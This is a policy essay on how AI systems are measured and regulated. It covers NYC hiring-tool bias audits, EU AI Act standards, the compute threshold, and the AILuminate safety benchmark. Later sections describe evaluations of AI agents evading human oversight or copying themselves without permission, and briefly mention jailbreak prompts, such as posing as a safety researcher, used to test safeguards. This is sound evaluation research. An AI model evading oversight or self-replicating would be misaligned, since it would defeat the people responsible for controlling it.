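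Under the Guidelines, a low ratio was supposed to lead to a check of whether the selection procedure was valid. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) describes the Guidelines as a framework for validation, in which an employer shows that a procedure with an adverse impact is nonetheless related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If a typing test had a low ratio, for example, the employer could try to show that faster typists did the job better. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that validity is still the right question to ask about AI. In her view, the question under civil rights law is whether a screening device, of any kind, measures what the job requires.

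New York City's law requires bias audits to calculate impact ratios but doesn't require them to validate the hiring tool. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) points out that the law never mentions the four-fifths rule but makes auditors use the same equations as a disparate-impact investigation. Those calculations don't show whether high scorers do the job better. The law comes closest to validation in the notice to candidates, which must identify the qualifications and characteristics that the tool assesses, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). But the audit doesn't test whether the tool measures them.

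This omission matters because a ratio can't distinguish a fair tool from a useless one. A program that gave every applicant a random score would have ratios close to 1 in a large sample, but it would be worthless for choosing employees. A Spanish test for interpreters might have a very low ratio for some groups and still be a good test. A validation study would show that the Spanish test is justified, but the random program would probably never have to undergo one, because federal law requires an employer to justify a procedure only after someone shows that it has a disparate impact. Adding this requirement to the city's law would therefore fix only part of the problem.

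Before the city finished its rules, some people wanted a broader audit. The Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, asked for clear rules on what counts as an adequate audit, preferably covering "factors beyond impact ratios". Its January 2023 letter appears in *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, which the city published.

### A rule of thumb

The four-fifths rule isn't the legal test for discrimination, although many people read 0.8 as a pass mark. Gerchick and colleagues quote the EEOC's description of the rule as "merely a rule of thumb", and an employer can lose a case with a ratio above 0.8 or win with a lower one. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, a plaintiff must show that a particular selection procedure causes a disparate impact. The employer must then prove that the procedure is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

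The threshold is unreliable on its own because it doesn't account for the number of applicants. Suppose 10,000 men and 10,000 women apply, and 50% of the men and 42% of the women advance. The ratio is 0.84, which satisfies the rule, but chance can't plausibly explain why 800 fewer women advance. If five of ten men and three of ten women advance, the ratio is 0.6, which fails the rule even though chance could easily explain the difference.

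### The planned federal repeal

The federal government now intends to abandon the Guidelines, including their method of validation. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department concluded in an opinion that they are unlawful and unconstitutional because they encourage race-conscious decisions. OPM, the federal personnel office, cited the opinion when it removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations. NT Lakis notes that federal agencies must still use job-related selection procedures.

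The EEOC's regulatory agenda projected that a final rule repealing its interpretive guidelines would come out in November 2026 and take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the commission had sent the repeal to the White House for review by late October. It is unclear whether the rule came out as planned.

Repeal would not end employers' liability. In its regulatory plan, the EEOC (2026) acknowledges that it can issue binding rules under Title VII only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting. The disparate-impact test is in the statute, so employers would still have to prove that a challenged tool is job-related, but they would lose the officially approved way of doing so. According to National Law Review, courts might keep using the Guidelines' principles anyway. The Supreme Court could make a larger change. Law360's *Employment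 Authority* reports that a case about disparate-impact liability is on its way there.

New York's impact ratio would remain in effect despite these changes, because it is in the city's own rules. But those rules take their race and sex categories from the EEO-1, a workforce report that large employers file with the EEOC every year. The EEOC has proposed abolishing that report too. If it does, the city may need to write its own list of categories.

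### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. This took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection and some employers overwrote old audits with new ones. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one.

In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. These low ratios appeared when auditors compared racial groups or combinations of race and sex, but not when they compared all men with all women. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of the white applicants' rate. The pattern was less clear in the rest.

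Auditors calculated the ratio in different ways. Dividing each group's rate by the highest group's rate can't produce a ratio above 1, yet 54% of the audits reported one above 1. Gerchick and colleagues attribute this mostly to auditors interpreting differently which groups could serve as the comparison. For example, an auditor who excludes a small group from the comparison but still reports its ratio can get 1.2. Two employers' ratios may therefore be different metrics.

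#### Test data and pooled data

The auditor is supposed to use historical data from real applicants, but may use test data if there isn't enough historical data for a statistically significant audit. Gerchick and colleagues found that 75% of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data. They couldn't tell for the other 9%.

Some of the test data had no clear connection to the tool. In one case, the auditor generated fake applicants' scores with a random number function in Python. In another, the test data produced the same selection rate for every group. An audit of random numbers would give much the same result whether the tool was fair or badly biased.

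Historical data can mislead too, because auditors may pool records from several employers that use the same tool. If one employer advances 50% of its applicants and another advances 5%, the pooled impact ratio may not match either employer's own ratio. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue that seemed to include results from the same analyses. Readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report.

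#### Applicants with no recorded race or sex

Applicants often don't state their race or sex, and auditors leave those applicants out of the calculation. In 83% of the audits in the sample, this information was missing for some applicants, and in several, far more applicants had missing data than complete data.

To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the highest and lowest selection rates each group could have had. If a group has $n$ known applicants, $s$ of whom advanced, and $x$ applicants are missing the relevant information, then

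$$\frac{s}{n+x} \leq \text{selection rate} \leq \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

Both bounds assume that all the applicants with missing demographic data belonged to the group. The lower bound assumes they were all rejected, and the upper bound that they all advanced. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, giving the women a published ratio of 0.9, but another 60 applicants didn't state their sex. The women's selection rate could be as low as 45/160, or 28%, or as high as 105/160, or 66%. Dividing by the men's 50% gives a ratio between 0.56 and 1.31.

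Among published ratios for which the calculation was possible, 70% had a lower bound below 0.8. This figure is close to a worst case, and Gerchick and colleagues recognise that applicants with missing information are unlikely to all belong to one group. If those applicants have the same demographic mix as everyone else, the figure falls to 28%. The law requires auditors to report only how many applicants had missing information, but they could easily narrow the range by also reporting how many of those applicants advanced.

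#### Verdicts the law doesn't provide

The city sets no pass mark, so some companies supplied their own verdicts. One audit based entirely on test data came with a dashboard that marked every result green for "clear". A vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version didn't appear to include the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" various standards, even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

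### Which employers publish

Wright and colleagues looked for audit reports and notices to candidates as a job seeker would. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checking the findings and contacting the employers, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

The other employers may or may not have broken the law, which applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's rules define that phrase narrowly. A tool qualifies only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said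 the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", since an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one.

A law firm that represents workers, Sanford Heisler Sharp, had predicted this in its January 2023 letter to the city. It expected employers to describe any tool as one part of a holistic decision in which no single factor carried the most weight.

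Of the 386 impact ratios that employers did publish, only nine were below the four-fifths line of 0.8, so about 98% were at or above it. (The paper gives 96%, but that doesn't match its own count.) Gerchick and colleagues found a low ratio in 53% of audits, which can be consistent with this result because an audit contains many ratios. The 386 came from 13 distinct reports, or about 30 each. If 2.3% of ratios are low and they occur at random, about half of all reports with 30 ratios will contain at least one low ratio. The samples also differ, since the later study covers another year of audits.

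Wright and colleagues suspect that employers with bad results kept them private. In a companion study, auditors told interviewers that many, if not most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Several also had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the audit. One employer took down a report that had shown impact ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas, though possibly because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

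Employers have a reason to do this. A year of daily violations at the top rate would cost $547,500, whereas a plaintiff could use a low published ratio as evidence in a much more expensive discrimination suit. Wright and colleagues say their data fit this explanation but can't prove it. If the explanation is right, the published ratios make hiring tools look fairer than they are, and requiring more accurate calculations wouldn't correct that.

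### How the city checked

The city relied on complaints to find violations, but applicants rarely know enough to complain. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's summary, the city had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases in the same material. The auditors also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% never reached the right department.

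These were failures to check conformity, which should be the easy part because a reviewer needs no theory of fairness to notice that a required figure is missing. The Comptroller's auditors found that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The department has since agreed to most of the auditors' recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

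### The case for publishing an imperfect number

Even some of the law's critics think it was worth passing. Sanford Heisler Sharp called it an "important first step" in the same letter in which the firm warned about loopholes. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to do good by making employers measure what their tools do, discuss the results and consider whether they need the tools at all. One company told the researchers it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City.

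Gerchick and colleagues could discover the random test scores and the ratios above 1 only because employers had to post their audit results. Before the law, an outsider would have had trouble finding any selection rates for these tools. A poorly chosen metric can still be useful if the counts behind it are public, because readers can use them to calculate a better one.

This is a good argument for mandatory disclosure, but a weaker one for the metric the city chose. The city could have required selection rates at the cutoffs employers actually use and put all the reports in one place, without first settling what fairness in hiring means. It could also have avoided suggesting to the public that a completed audit shows a tool is unbiased. Gerchick and colleagues cite news coverage from 2023 saying that companies would have to prove their software "isn't sexist or racist", which the law has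 never required.

Whether the law has reduced discrimination is still unknown. Employers don't have to publish impact ratios for human recruiters, so an applicant who sees a ratio of 0.75 for a tool can't tell whether a person would treat them better or worse. If employers abandon their tools because of the law, discrimination by software will fall, but discrimination in hiring overall could rise or fall. The New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees.

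## European standards and the presumption of conformity

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, mostly leaves the choice of metric to the company that provides the system, whereas New York City fixed the formula that its auditors must use. A vendor selling a hiring tool in Europe will have to pick accuracy metrics, declare them and be ready to defend them to a regulator. Following a harmonised standard would make that defence easier. But by late October 2026 only one such standard had legal force, and it covers how a company manages its work, not how it should measure accuracy.

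### How a standard gets legal force

The Act's main technical requirements apply to "high-risk" AI systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a summary that its research service updated in October 2026, a system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if it has a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring or law enforcement. Articles 9 to 15 cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, mostly in general terms.

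CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations made up of national standards bodies, are responsible for turning these terms into engineering requirements. The Commission first asked them to do so in May 2023, before the Act had passed, with a deadline of April 2025, which they missed. The revised request, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), listed ten areas and gave them ten more weeks, until 31 August 2025, but they missed that deadline too.

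Their joint committee, JTC 21, writes the drafts. National members and other interested parties can comment on each draft in a public enquiry, and a formal vote normally follows. The European Commission told the EU's Ombudsman in February 2026 that it has registered seven officials as observers, who advise on the law but don't vote or write the text.

The Commission then reviews the finished standard. If it is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Under Article 40 of the Act, a system that follows the cited standard is presumed to conform with the requirements the standard covers, and authorities that disagree have to prove otherwise. The European Parliament or a member state can still object after the reference is published, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw it.

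A standard gives no presumption of conformity until the European Commission cites it, but people sometimes claim the presumption earlier. In July 2026, the British Standards Institution released its edition of the quality management standard and described it as "providing presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act". The Commission didn't cite the standard until October, and a quality management standard can't cover the whole Act.

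### What Article 15 asks for

Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's lifecycle. The provider must declare the accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. A robust system copes with errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those in its surroundings. The article lists no metrics and sets no minimum score, but it requires the Commission to work with bodies such as metrology authorities to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The legislators evidently recognised that many of these methods did not yet exist.

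The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC goes further on accuracy, requiring standards that make providers "select, declare, and reliably measure and validate the effectiveness of" their accuracy metrics. This is the closest the request comes to requiring construct validity, but it doesn't specify what evidence would be enough. For robustness, it only requires the standards to cover everything in the relevant paragraph of Article 15.

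The request also defines accuracy as the capability to perform the task for which the system was designed, and warns against confusing this with "statistical accuracy". The two can differ greatly. Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs and expert recruiters would advance 100 of them. A tool that rejects everyone agrees with the recruiters about 900 applicants, so its statistical accuracy is 90%. A tool that advances 80 of those 100, along with 120 others, agrees with the recruiters about 860 applicants, so its statistical accuracy is only 86%, even though it finds most of the applicants they would advance.

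The vendor of the second tool could declare that it finds 80% of the applicants whom recruiters would advance. That is more informative, but it still measures agreement with recruiters. If the tool is meant to find people who will do the job well, the vendor would have to validate the metric by following up on the people hired, and ideally on some of those the tool would have rejected. It's unclear whether the final standards will require this kind of follow-up.

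### The first cited standard

EN 18286:2026 sets requirements for a quality management system, the policies, responsibilities and records a company uses to control its work. It supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have such a system. CEN and CENELEC published the standard in July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, it took legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission's decision citing it appeared in the Official Journal. CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes a framework for governance, lifecycle control and documentation, though it also announces that "This standard changes everything".

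iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry, reproduces the contents list and definitions of the October 2025 draft. Its clauses cover matters such as management responsibility, staff competence, data management and the reporting of serious incidents. One is about verification and validation, but none of the headings names a metric or a pass mark.

The draft's introduction treats quality as compliance with the Act's requirements for providers. It defines effectiveness as the extent to which a company carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results. By that definition, a vendor that planned to reach 90% statistical accuracy and did so would be effective, even if its tool rejected everyone. The final text may differ, but a management standard can't do much about a badly chosen metric unless another standard specifies how to choose a good one.

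EN 18286 could still make metrics easier to validate later. The draft has clauses on monitoring systems after release and reporting serious incidents. If companies keep good records of both, researchers could compare systems' scores before release with the harm those systems later caused.

The Commission's review did find one mismatch between a standard and what the law was meant to protect. Adopting ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for AI management systems, would have saved a lot of time, but the Commission ruled it unsuitable for Article 17 because it used a different concept of risk. JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's research centre, explains that international standards tend to deal with risks to the objectives of the organisation using AI, whereas the Act is about risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.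 A company could manage the first kind of risk very well while harming the public.

### The missing standards on accuracy, robustness and bias

None of the other standards the Commission requested had reached the Official Journal by late October 2026. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists the committee's major drafts as of July. One covers evaluation methods for accurate computer vision systems, and another covers bias. A draft on accurate language processing is under way at the international level.

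No major European draft on the list has "robustness" in its title, although another standard could cover the subject. A published international series covers the robustness of neural networks, but a company that follows it gets no presumption of conformity unless CEN and CENELEC adopt it and the Commission cites it.

The texts differ in how much they settle:

| Text | Status in late October 2026 | Metric, threshold or procedure? | Evidence of validity |
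|---|---|---|---|
| Article 15 | Law, but not yet applicable | Procedure: providers declare accuracy metrics and levels | Not specified |
| Commission's request on accuracy | Issued June 2025 | Procedure, plus metrics for certain systems "where justified" | Providers must "validate the effectiveness" of metrics |
| Commission's request on robustness | Issued June 2025 | Neither a metric nor a threshold | Not specified |
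| EN 18286, quality management | Cited | Procedure, judging by the 2025 draft | A general clause on verification and validation |
| prEN 18281, computer vision | Draft | Evaluation methods, by its title | Undecided until the text is final |
| prEN 18283, bias | Draft | "Concepts, measures and requirements", by its title | Undecided until the text is final |

("Measures" could mean either metrics or safeguards.)

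The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were late and partly because member states had been slow to set up their authorities. Systems with uses listed in Annex III, including hiring tools, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, 16 months longer than before. AI in regulated products has until 2 August 2028, a year longer.

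A vendor that has lawfully put a hiring tool on the market before the new date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Software vendors change their products often, so this exemption may not last long for most tools, but it gives vendors a reason to avoid significant changes to old systems.

### The case for leaving the metric open

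The JRC brief has the best available answer to the complaint that these standards don't specify which metrics to use. It argues that it may not be possible to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system, and that a general standard should instead make sure the metrics a provider selects are "demonstrably appropriate and effective". It also says that standards on data quality should specify what evidence providers need for their choice of metrics.

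This position is reasonable because a tool that screens job applications and one that detects tumours need different metrics, and the harm from a missed tumour has no obvious equivalent in hiring. A procedural standard also lets a vendor switch to a better metric without waiting years for a committee to revise the text.

The approach depends on someone checking the provider's reasons. For hiring tools, the provider normally carries out the conformity assessment itself. Among the uses listed in Annex III, the new regulation's codes for outside assessment bodies currently cover only biometric systems. A provider could therefore choose statistical accuracy, write a weak justification and approve it, and the justification might go unread outside the company until something went wrong.

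The JRC also warns against requirements that are too abstract or open, and guidance alone can't confer a presumption of conformity. The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards rules out wording that leaves room for arbitrary choices. The drafters therefore have to leave the choice of metric open but stop providers from picking whichever one makes their system look best. A standard that required only a written rationale would be easy to satisfy, so they could instead specify the evidence, for example by making every provider report how a trivial system would score and compare its own scores with outcomes in real use.

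The checklist also includes a criterion that tests be "reproducible and appropriate", so that they can demonstrate compliance objectively. Reproducibility is a matter of reliability and is fairly easy to check. Whether "appropriate" amounts to a check of construct validity will depend on how hard the reviewers press the drafters for evidence. In February 2025, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. But the Commission says it can't interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard was properly developed and fits the law. That could make it hard to reject a metric just because it is unproven.

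### Publishing before answering the comments

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to finish the key standards by the end of 2026. A small group of experts already active in the committee would complete six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups could comment on each draft before it went to public enquiry. If the enquiry result was positive, the standard could skip the formal vote. CEN and CENELEC said the committee would then deal with any comments from the enquiry in the next version, which it would start preparing immediately after publication.

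CEN and CENELEC could therefore publish a standard with a fault that people had already pointed out. Suppose a draft on bias told vendors to compare groups at the median score, as New York City's rules do, and a commenter pointed out the problem with high cutoffs. If enough national members approved the draft anyway, it could be published unchanged. The Commission might refuse to cite the standard, but if it did cite it, vendors could rely on the faulty metric until a new version replaced it.

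Accelerated drug approval is a similar compromise, except that the manufacturer must then run a confirmatory trial. CEN and CENELEC have promised only a revision, which a committee can complete without collecting any data on whether the metric works.

EN 18286 doesn't seem to have skipped the formal approval vote, since its iTeh Standards entry records that one closed on 11 June 2026. The other requested standards were still in development in October, so no standard cited under the Act appears to have skipped the vote so far.

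CEN and CENELEC called the measure exceptional and temporary, but CEN now plans to make direct publication the default. Under CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process*, a standard goes straight from a positive enquiry to publication unless the committee makes technical changes after the enquiry, which would require a formal vote. The first batch of reforms was due in the last quarter of 2026. Most standards probably lose little, because a formal vote on an unchanged text adds months but not much scrutiny. But when a safety metric is disputed, the committee has a reason to put off fixing a problem, since the fix would trigger a vote.

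### What outsiders can see

Outsiders will struggle to find out why the drafters preferred one metric to another, because CEN and CENELEC's policy is to keep working documents within the organisations involved. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns on corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents made public, and argued that large technology companies dominated the committee.

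The Commission replied that it had no record of the experts' affiliations. It cited a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. It also defended the role of industry, which has much of the necessary expertise and will be the main user of the standards. Counting experts can't settle the dispute, because a few well-funded experts who attend every meeting may have more influence than many who attend occasionally.

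In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho told the Commission that important issues remained with agendas, minutes and the committee's composition. The EU's highest court had ruled in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in access to approved harmonised standards. It had not decided whether this also applies to documents from the drafting process, and the Commission thinks it does not.

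Anjinho closed the case on 25 November. According to the summary, European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), Anjinho found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but encouraged it to use the means it has to make standards bodies more transparent. The Ombudsman publicised that request two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

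The minutes and working documents would be more useful than a list of members for judging whether a metric is valid. A finished standard can specify how a vendor should calculate a number without including the evidence the drafters considered or the objections they rejected. An outside researcher would need both to know which assumptions most need testing.

### Training compute as a legal proxy

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, have their own rules under the Act. As of October 2026 the Commission hadn't requested any harmonised standards for them. But the Act itself sets a threshold for a metric, the amount of computation used to train the model.

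Article 51 places extra duties on models with "systemic risk", which include those with "high-impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This is a construct, and it is hard to measure. The Act therefore presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A common approximation for the training compute of a language model is

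$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and $D$ is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would use about $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations and stay below the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens it would use $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ and go over, even if the extra text barely improved it.

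A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and two people with the same records should get nearly the same answer. But compute is much weaker as a measure of capability, because better training methods let developers get more from the same amount. A model below the threshold of $10^{25}$ floating-point operations today may be more capable than one that crossed it a few years ago. The capability that the threshold is meant to identify is also defined relative to the most advanced models, so a model that only just exceeds the threshold falls further behind as those models improve.

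The Act has ways to correct both kinds of error. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model, exceptionally, doesn't present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The Commission can reject this argument if it isn't well enough substantiated. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, taking into account factors such as its benchmark results and number of users, and it can change the threshold itself.

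This presumption works against the developer, whereas the one for harmonised standards works in its favour. That seems a sensible way to use an unproven metric, since a developer flagged by mistake faces some paperwork and has a chance to object. Still, the most obvious evidence for a rebuttal is evaluations showing that the model is much less capable than the leading ones. Those evaluations rely on benchmarks, whose own validity may be in doubt.

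### Evaluations under the Code of Practice

In place of harmonised standards, the Commission points developers to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025. The Code can help developers show that they comply with the Act, but the 2026 regulation confirms that codes of practice don't grant a presumption of conformity.

The Code's safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk. Companies that sign it commit to evaluating their models for four risks in particular: loss of control, offensive cyber operations, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They can use question sets, red-teaming, human uplift studies (which test how much a model helps people do something dangerous) and other methods. They must also make a serious effort to draw out what their models can do and, in many cases,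 bring in independent evaluators.

Under the Code, developers define their own risk tiers and justify what they consider acceptable. The Code doesn't prescribe a particular benchmark or pass mark, but evaluations should have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that results are a good guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. On paper, the Code's demand for validity is clearer than Article 15's, although following the Code gives a developer less legal protection than following a cited standard.

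Popular benchmarks can't meet much of this demand. In *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), Prandi, Suriani and colleagues used an AI judge to match 194,955 questions from widely used benchmarks to the capabilities and tendencies listed in the EU's framework. The largest share of the relevant questions concerned the tendency to hallucinate. No question covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development, all of which matter for loss of control.

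The zeros depend on which benchmarks the researchers included and how the judge interpreted each category, so they don't mean that nobody tests for these capabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, has built RepliBench to test the skills an AI agent would need to copy itself without permission. Question sets are also a poor way to find out whether an agent can evade oversight, since it could know the right answer but be unable to carry it out, or be able to evade oversight despite answering wrongly. A developer that wants evidence about loss of control will have to run agents on realistic tasks, and the Code leaves it largely to the developer to show that those tasks measure the right thing.

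## Safety grades and perplexity as industry yardsticks

The AI industry has also developed its own yardsticks. MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that grew out of a project to measure computing speed, publishes safety grades for chatbots, from Poor to Excellent, and is helping to write international standards. OpenAI's leaders want rival companies to agree on limits to how capable their models become, measured by perplexity (which reflects how well a model predicts text), but this is still only a proposal.

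### How AILuminate tests a chatbot

MLCommons' benchmark, AILuminate, sends a chatbot 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 hazards, and counts the replies that break the benchmark's rules (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILUMINATE*, 2025). Five of the hazards are physical: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and weapons of mass destruction or high-yield explosives. Five are nonphysical: nonviolent crimes, hate, privacy, defamation and intellectual property. The other two, sexual content and specialized advice, matter only in some settings.

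Three outside suppliers each wrote about a third of the prompts. Half the prompts imitate a naive user who directly asks for something harmful. The other half imitate someone who knows a little about safeguards and might, for example, pretend to be a safety researcher. None imitate an expert attacker who keeps adjusting the request until it works, and each conversation ends after one reply.

MLCommons keeps the official prompts secret so that developers can't train their models on them. Developers can ask for a separate practice set of the same size, a tenth of which is public. Both sets are random draws from the same pool, so a chatbot that does much better on the practice set has probably learned those prompts. MLCommons also holds some prompts in reserve to swap into the official set.

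The rules for judging replies narrow what the test measures in ways a buyer might not expect. For medical, legal, financial and electoral questions, the judge checks whether a reply that gives advice includes a disclaimer, and ignores whether the advice is right. A reply that gives a patient the wrong dose of a medicine passes if it adds that the patient should consult a doctor, and a reply with the right dose fails without that warning. The hospital in the earlier example would learn almost nothing about the quality of the chatbot's medical advice from this part of the test.

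All the prompts are designed to elicit a bad reply, so a chatbot that refused every request would be graded Excellent. The Chinese refusal standard avoids this by also testing chatbots on harmless questions.

### How accurate the judge has to be

MLCommons uses an ensemble of AI models to check whether each reply breaks the rules. Some are open safety classifiers that MLCommons trained further, and others are general-purpose models with special instructions. Using several models reduces the risk of bias toward chatbots from any one model's developer. MLCommons doesn't disclose which models it uses, because a developer could otherwise filter its chatbot's replies with the same models and get a perfect score even if the chatbot wasn't perfectly safe.

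People rate a small share of the replies to check the ensemble's accuracy, and Ghosh and colleagues list uncertainty about the evaluator among the benchmark's limits. The evaluator has to be extremely accurate at the top of the scale, because an Excellent grade requires violations on less than 0.1% of prompts, or fewer than 12 out of 12,000. If the evaluator wrongly flagged one acceptable reply in 500, a chatbot with no violations would appear to have 24 and miss the grade.

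MLCommons sets the other grades by comparing a chatbot's violations with those of a reference system. The last column shows what the rules would mean if the reference system broke the rules on 2% of prompts:

| Grade | Rule | Violation rate if the reference is at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% of replies violate | Under 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half as many violations as the reference | 0.1% to 1% |
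| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times as many | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | More than three times as many | Over 6% |

Comparing systems cancels out some of the judge's errors. If the judge misses a fifth of every system's violations, the ratios stay the same. But false alarms distort the ratios. Suppose the reference violates the rules on 2% of prompts and a chatbot on 0.5%, which deserves a grade of Very Good. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of acceptable replies, the measured rates become about 4.0% and 2.5%. The ratio rises from 0.25 to 0.63, and the chatbot's grade drops to Good.

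The judge's errors may also differ between chatbots. MLCommons could tune the judge on the prompts, which it knows in advance, but it can't know how future chatbots will reply. A new model with an unusual style could get a grade that is too high or too low. Schultzberg gives a similar example, in which a judge was less accurate on the newer version of an agent.

A buyer also can't tell from a grade how often a chatbot misbehaves without knowing the reference system's rate. A chatbot that breaks the rules on 5% of prompts is graded Good if the reference system's rate is 6%, Fair if it is 2% and Poor if it is 1.5%. Grading against a reference gives developers a realistic target. But as chatbots improve, MLCommons will have to either keep an old reference that almost every chatbot beats or adopt a new one, which would make old and new grades hard to compare.

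MLCommons reports a grade for each hazard and an overall grade, so a buyer can see whether a chatbot's failures are concentrated in one area. The hazard grades are less precise than the overall grade because each is based on only 1,000 prompts. If the same 0.1% threshold applies, an Excellent on weapons requires zero violations, and a chatbot with none could still have a true violation rate of up to about 0.3%.

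### What MLCommons validated

MLCommons evaluated the prompts for variety, realism and coverage of the hazards. Fifteen volunteers each checked the realism of 30 to 50 prompts, so they made at most 750 checks across four languages. Ghosh and colleagues also compared the lengths of the prompts with those of real users' messages. These checks and the human ratings of replies provide some evidence for the scoring and the choice of prompts.

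AILuminate's grades don't show that a chatbot with a better grade causes less harm. The paper defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how severe its consequences would be, but AILuminate doesn't estimate either for real use. The paper says that the hazard taxonomy "was not developed for assessing the risk of actual harm" and that no evaluation can guarantee safety. These warnings are fair, but they are somewhat at odds with the name "AI Risk and Reliability Benchmark" and with the suggestion that organisations use the results to decide whether a system is ready to deploy.

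In the missing study, skilled testers who don't know the grades would try to misuse chatbots from each of the five grades over long conversations. If testers got as much dangerous help from the Very Good chatbots as from the Fair ones, the difference between those grades would mean little. The study should check each hazard separately, since a grade could predict misuse for scams but not for weapons.

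MLCommons could start with its own data. Its draft jailbreak benchmark uses the same hazards and judging but adds attacks designed to get around safeguards, and measures how much worse each system then performs. Comparing the ordinary grades with these results would show whether the systems keep the same ranking under attack. Outsiders can't easily make this comparison because MLCommons has removed the systems' names from the draft results.

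### AILuminate and ISO standards

MLCommons reports that two international standards on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119-2 and 42119-3, cite its benchmarks as examples of standardized testing methods. A buyer may well take these citations as an endorsement, though they don't require anyone to use AILuminate and aren't evidence that its grades are valid.

MLCommons is also contributing to ISO/IEC 42119-8, which covers quality assessment of generative AI systems that take text prompts and produce text. According to ISO, the international standards organisation, "quality" includes safety, and the document will cover red-teaming, documentation and ways to interpret results. In June 2026 ISO's catalogue still listed it as under development. The responsible committee had registered the project (stage 20.00), and a working group had prepared a draft. It will be a technical specification, which ISO uses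 for subjects that aren't yet ready for a full international standard.

MLCommons describes the project as an attempt to define what makes a benchmark useful, so it is a good place to require evidence of construct validity, such as comparisons of benchmark scores with outcomes outside the test. If the document covers only how to build prompts, run the test and report results, AILuminate could meet its requirements without anyone learning whether a chatbot graded Good is safer than one graded Fair.

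### What perplexity measures

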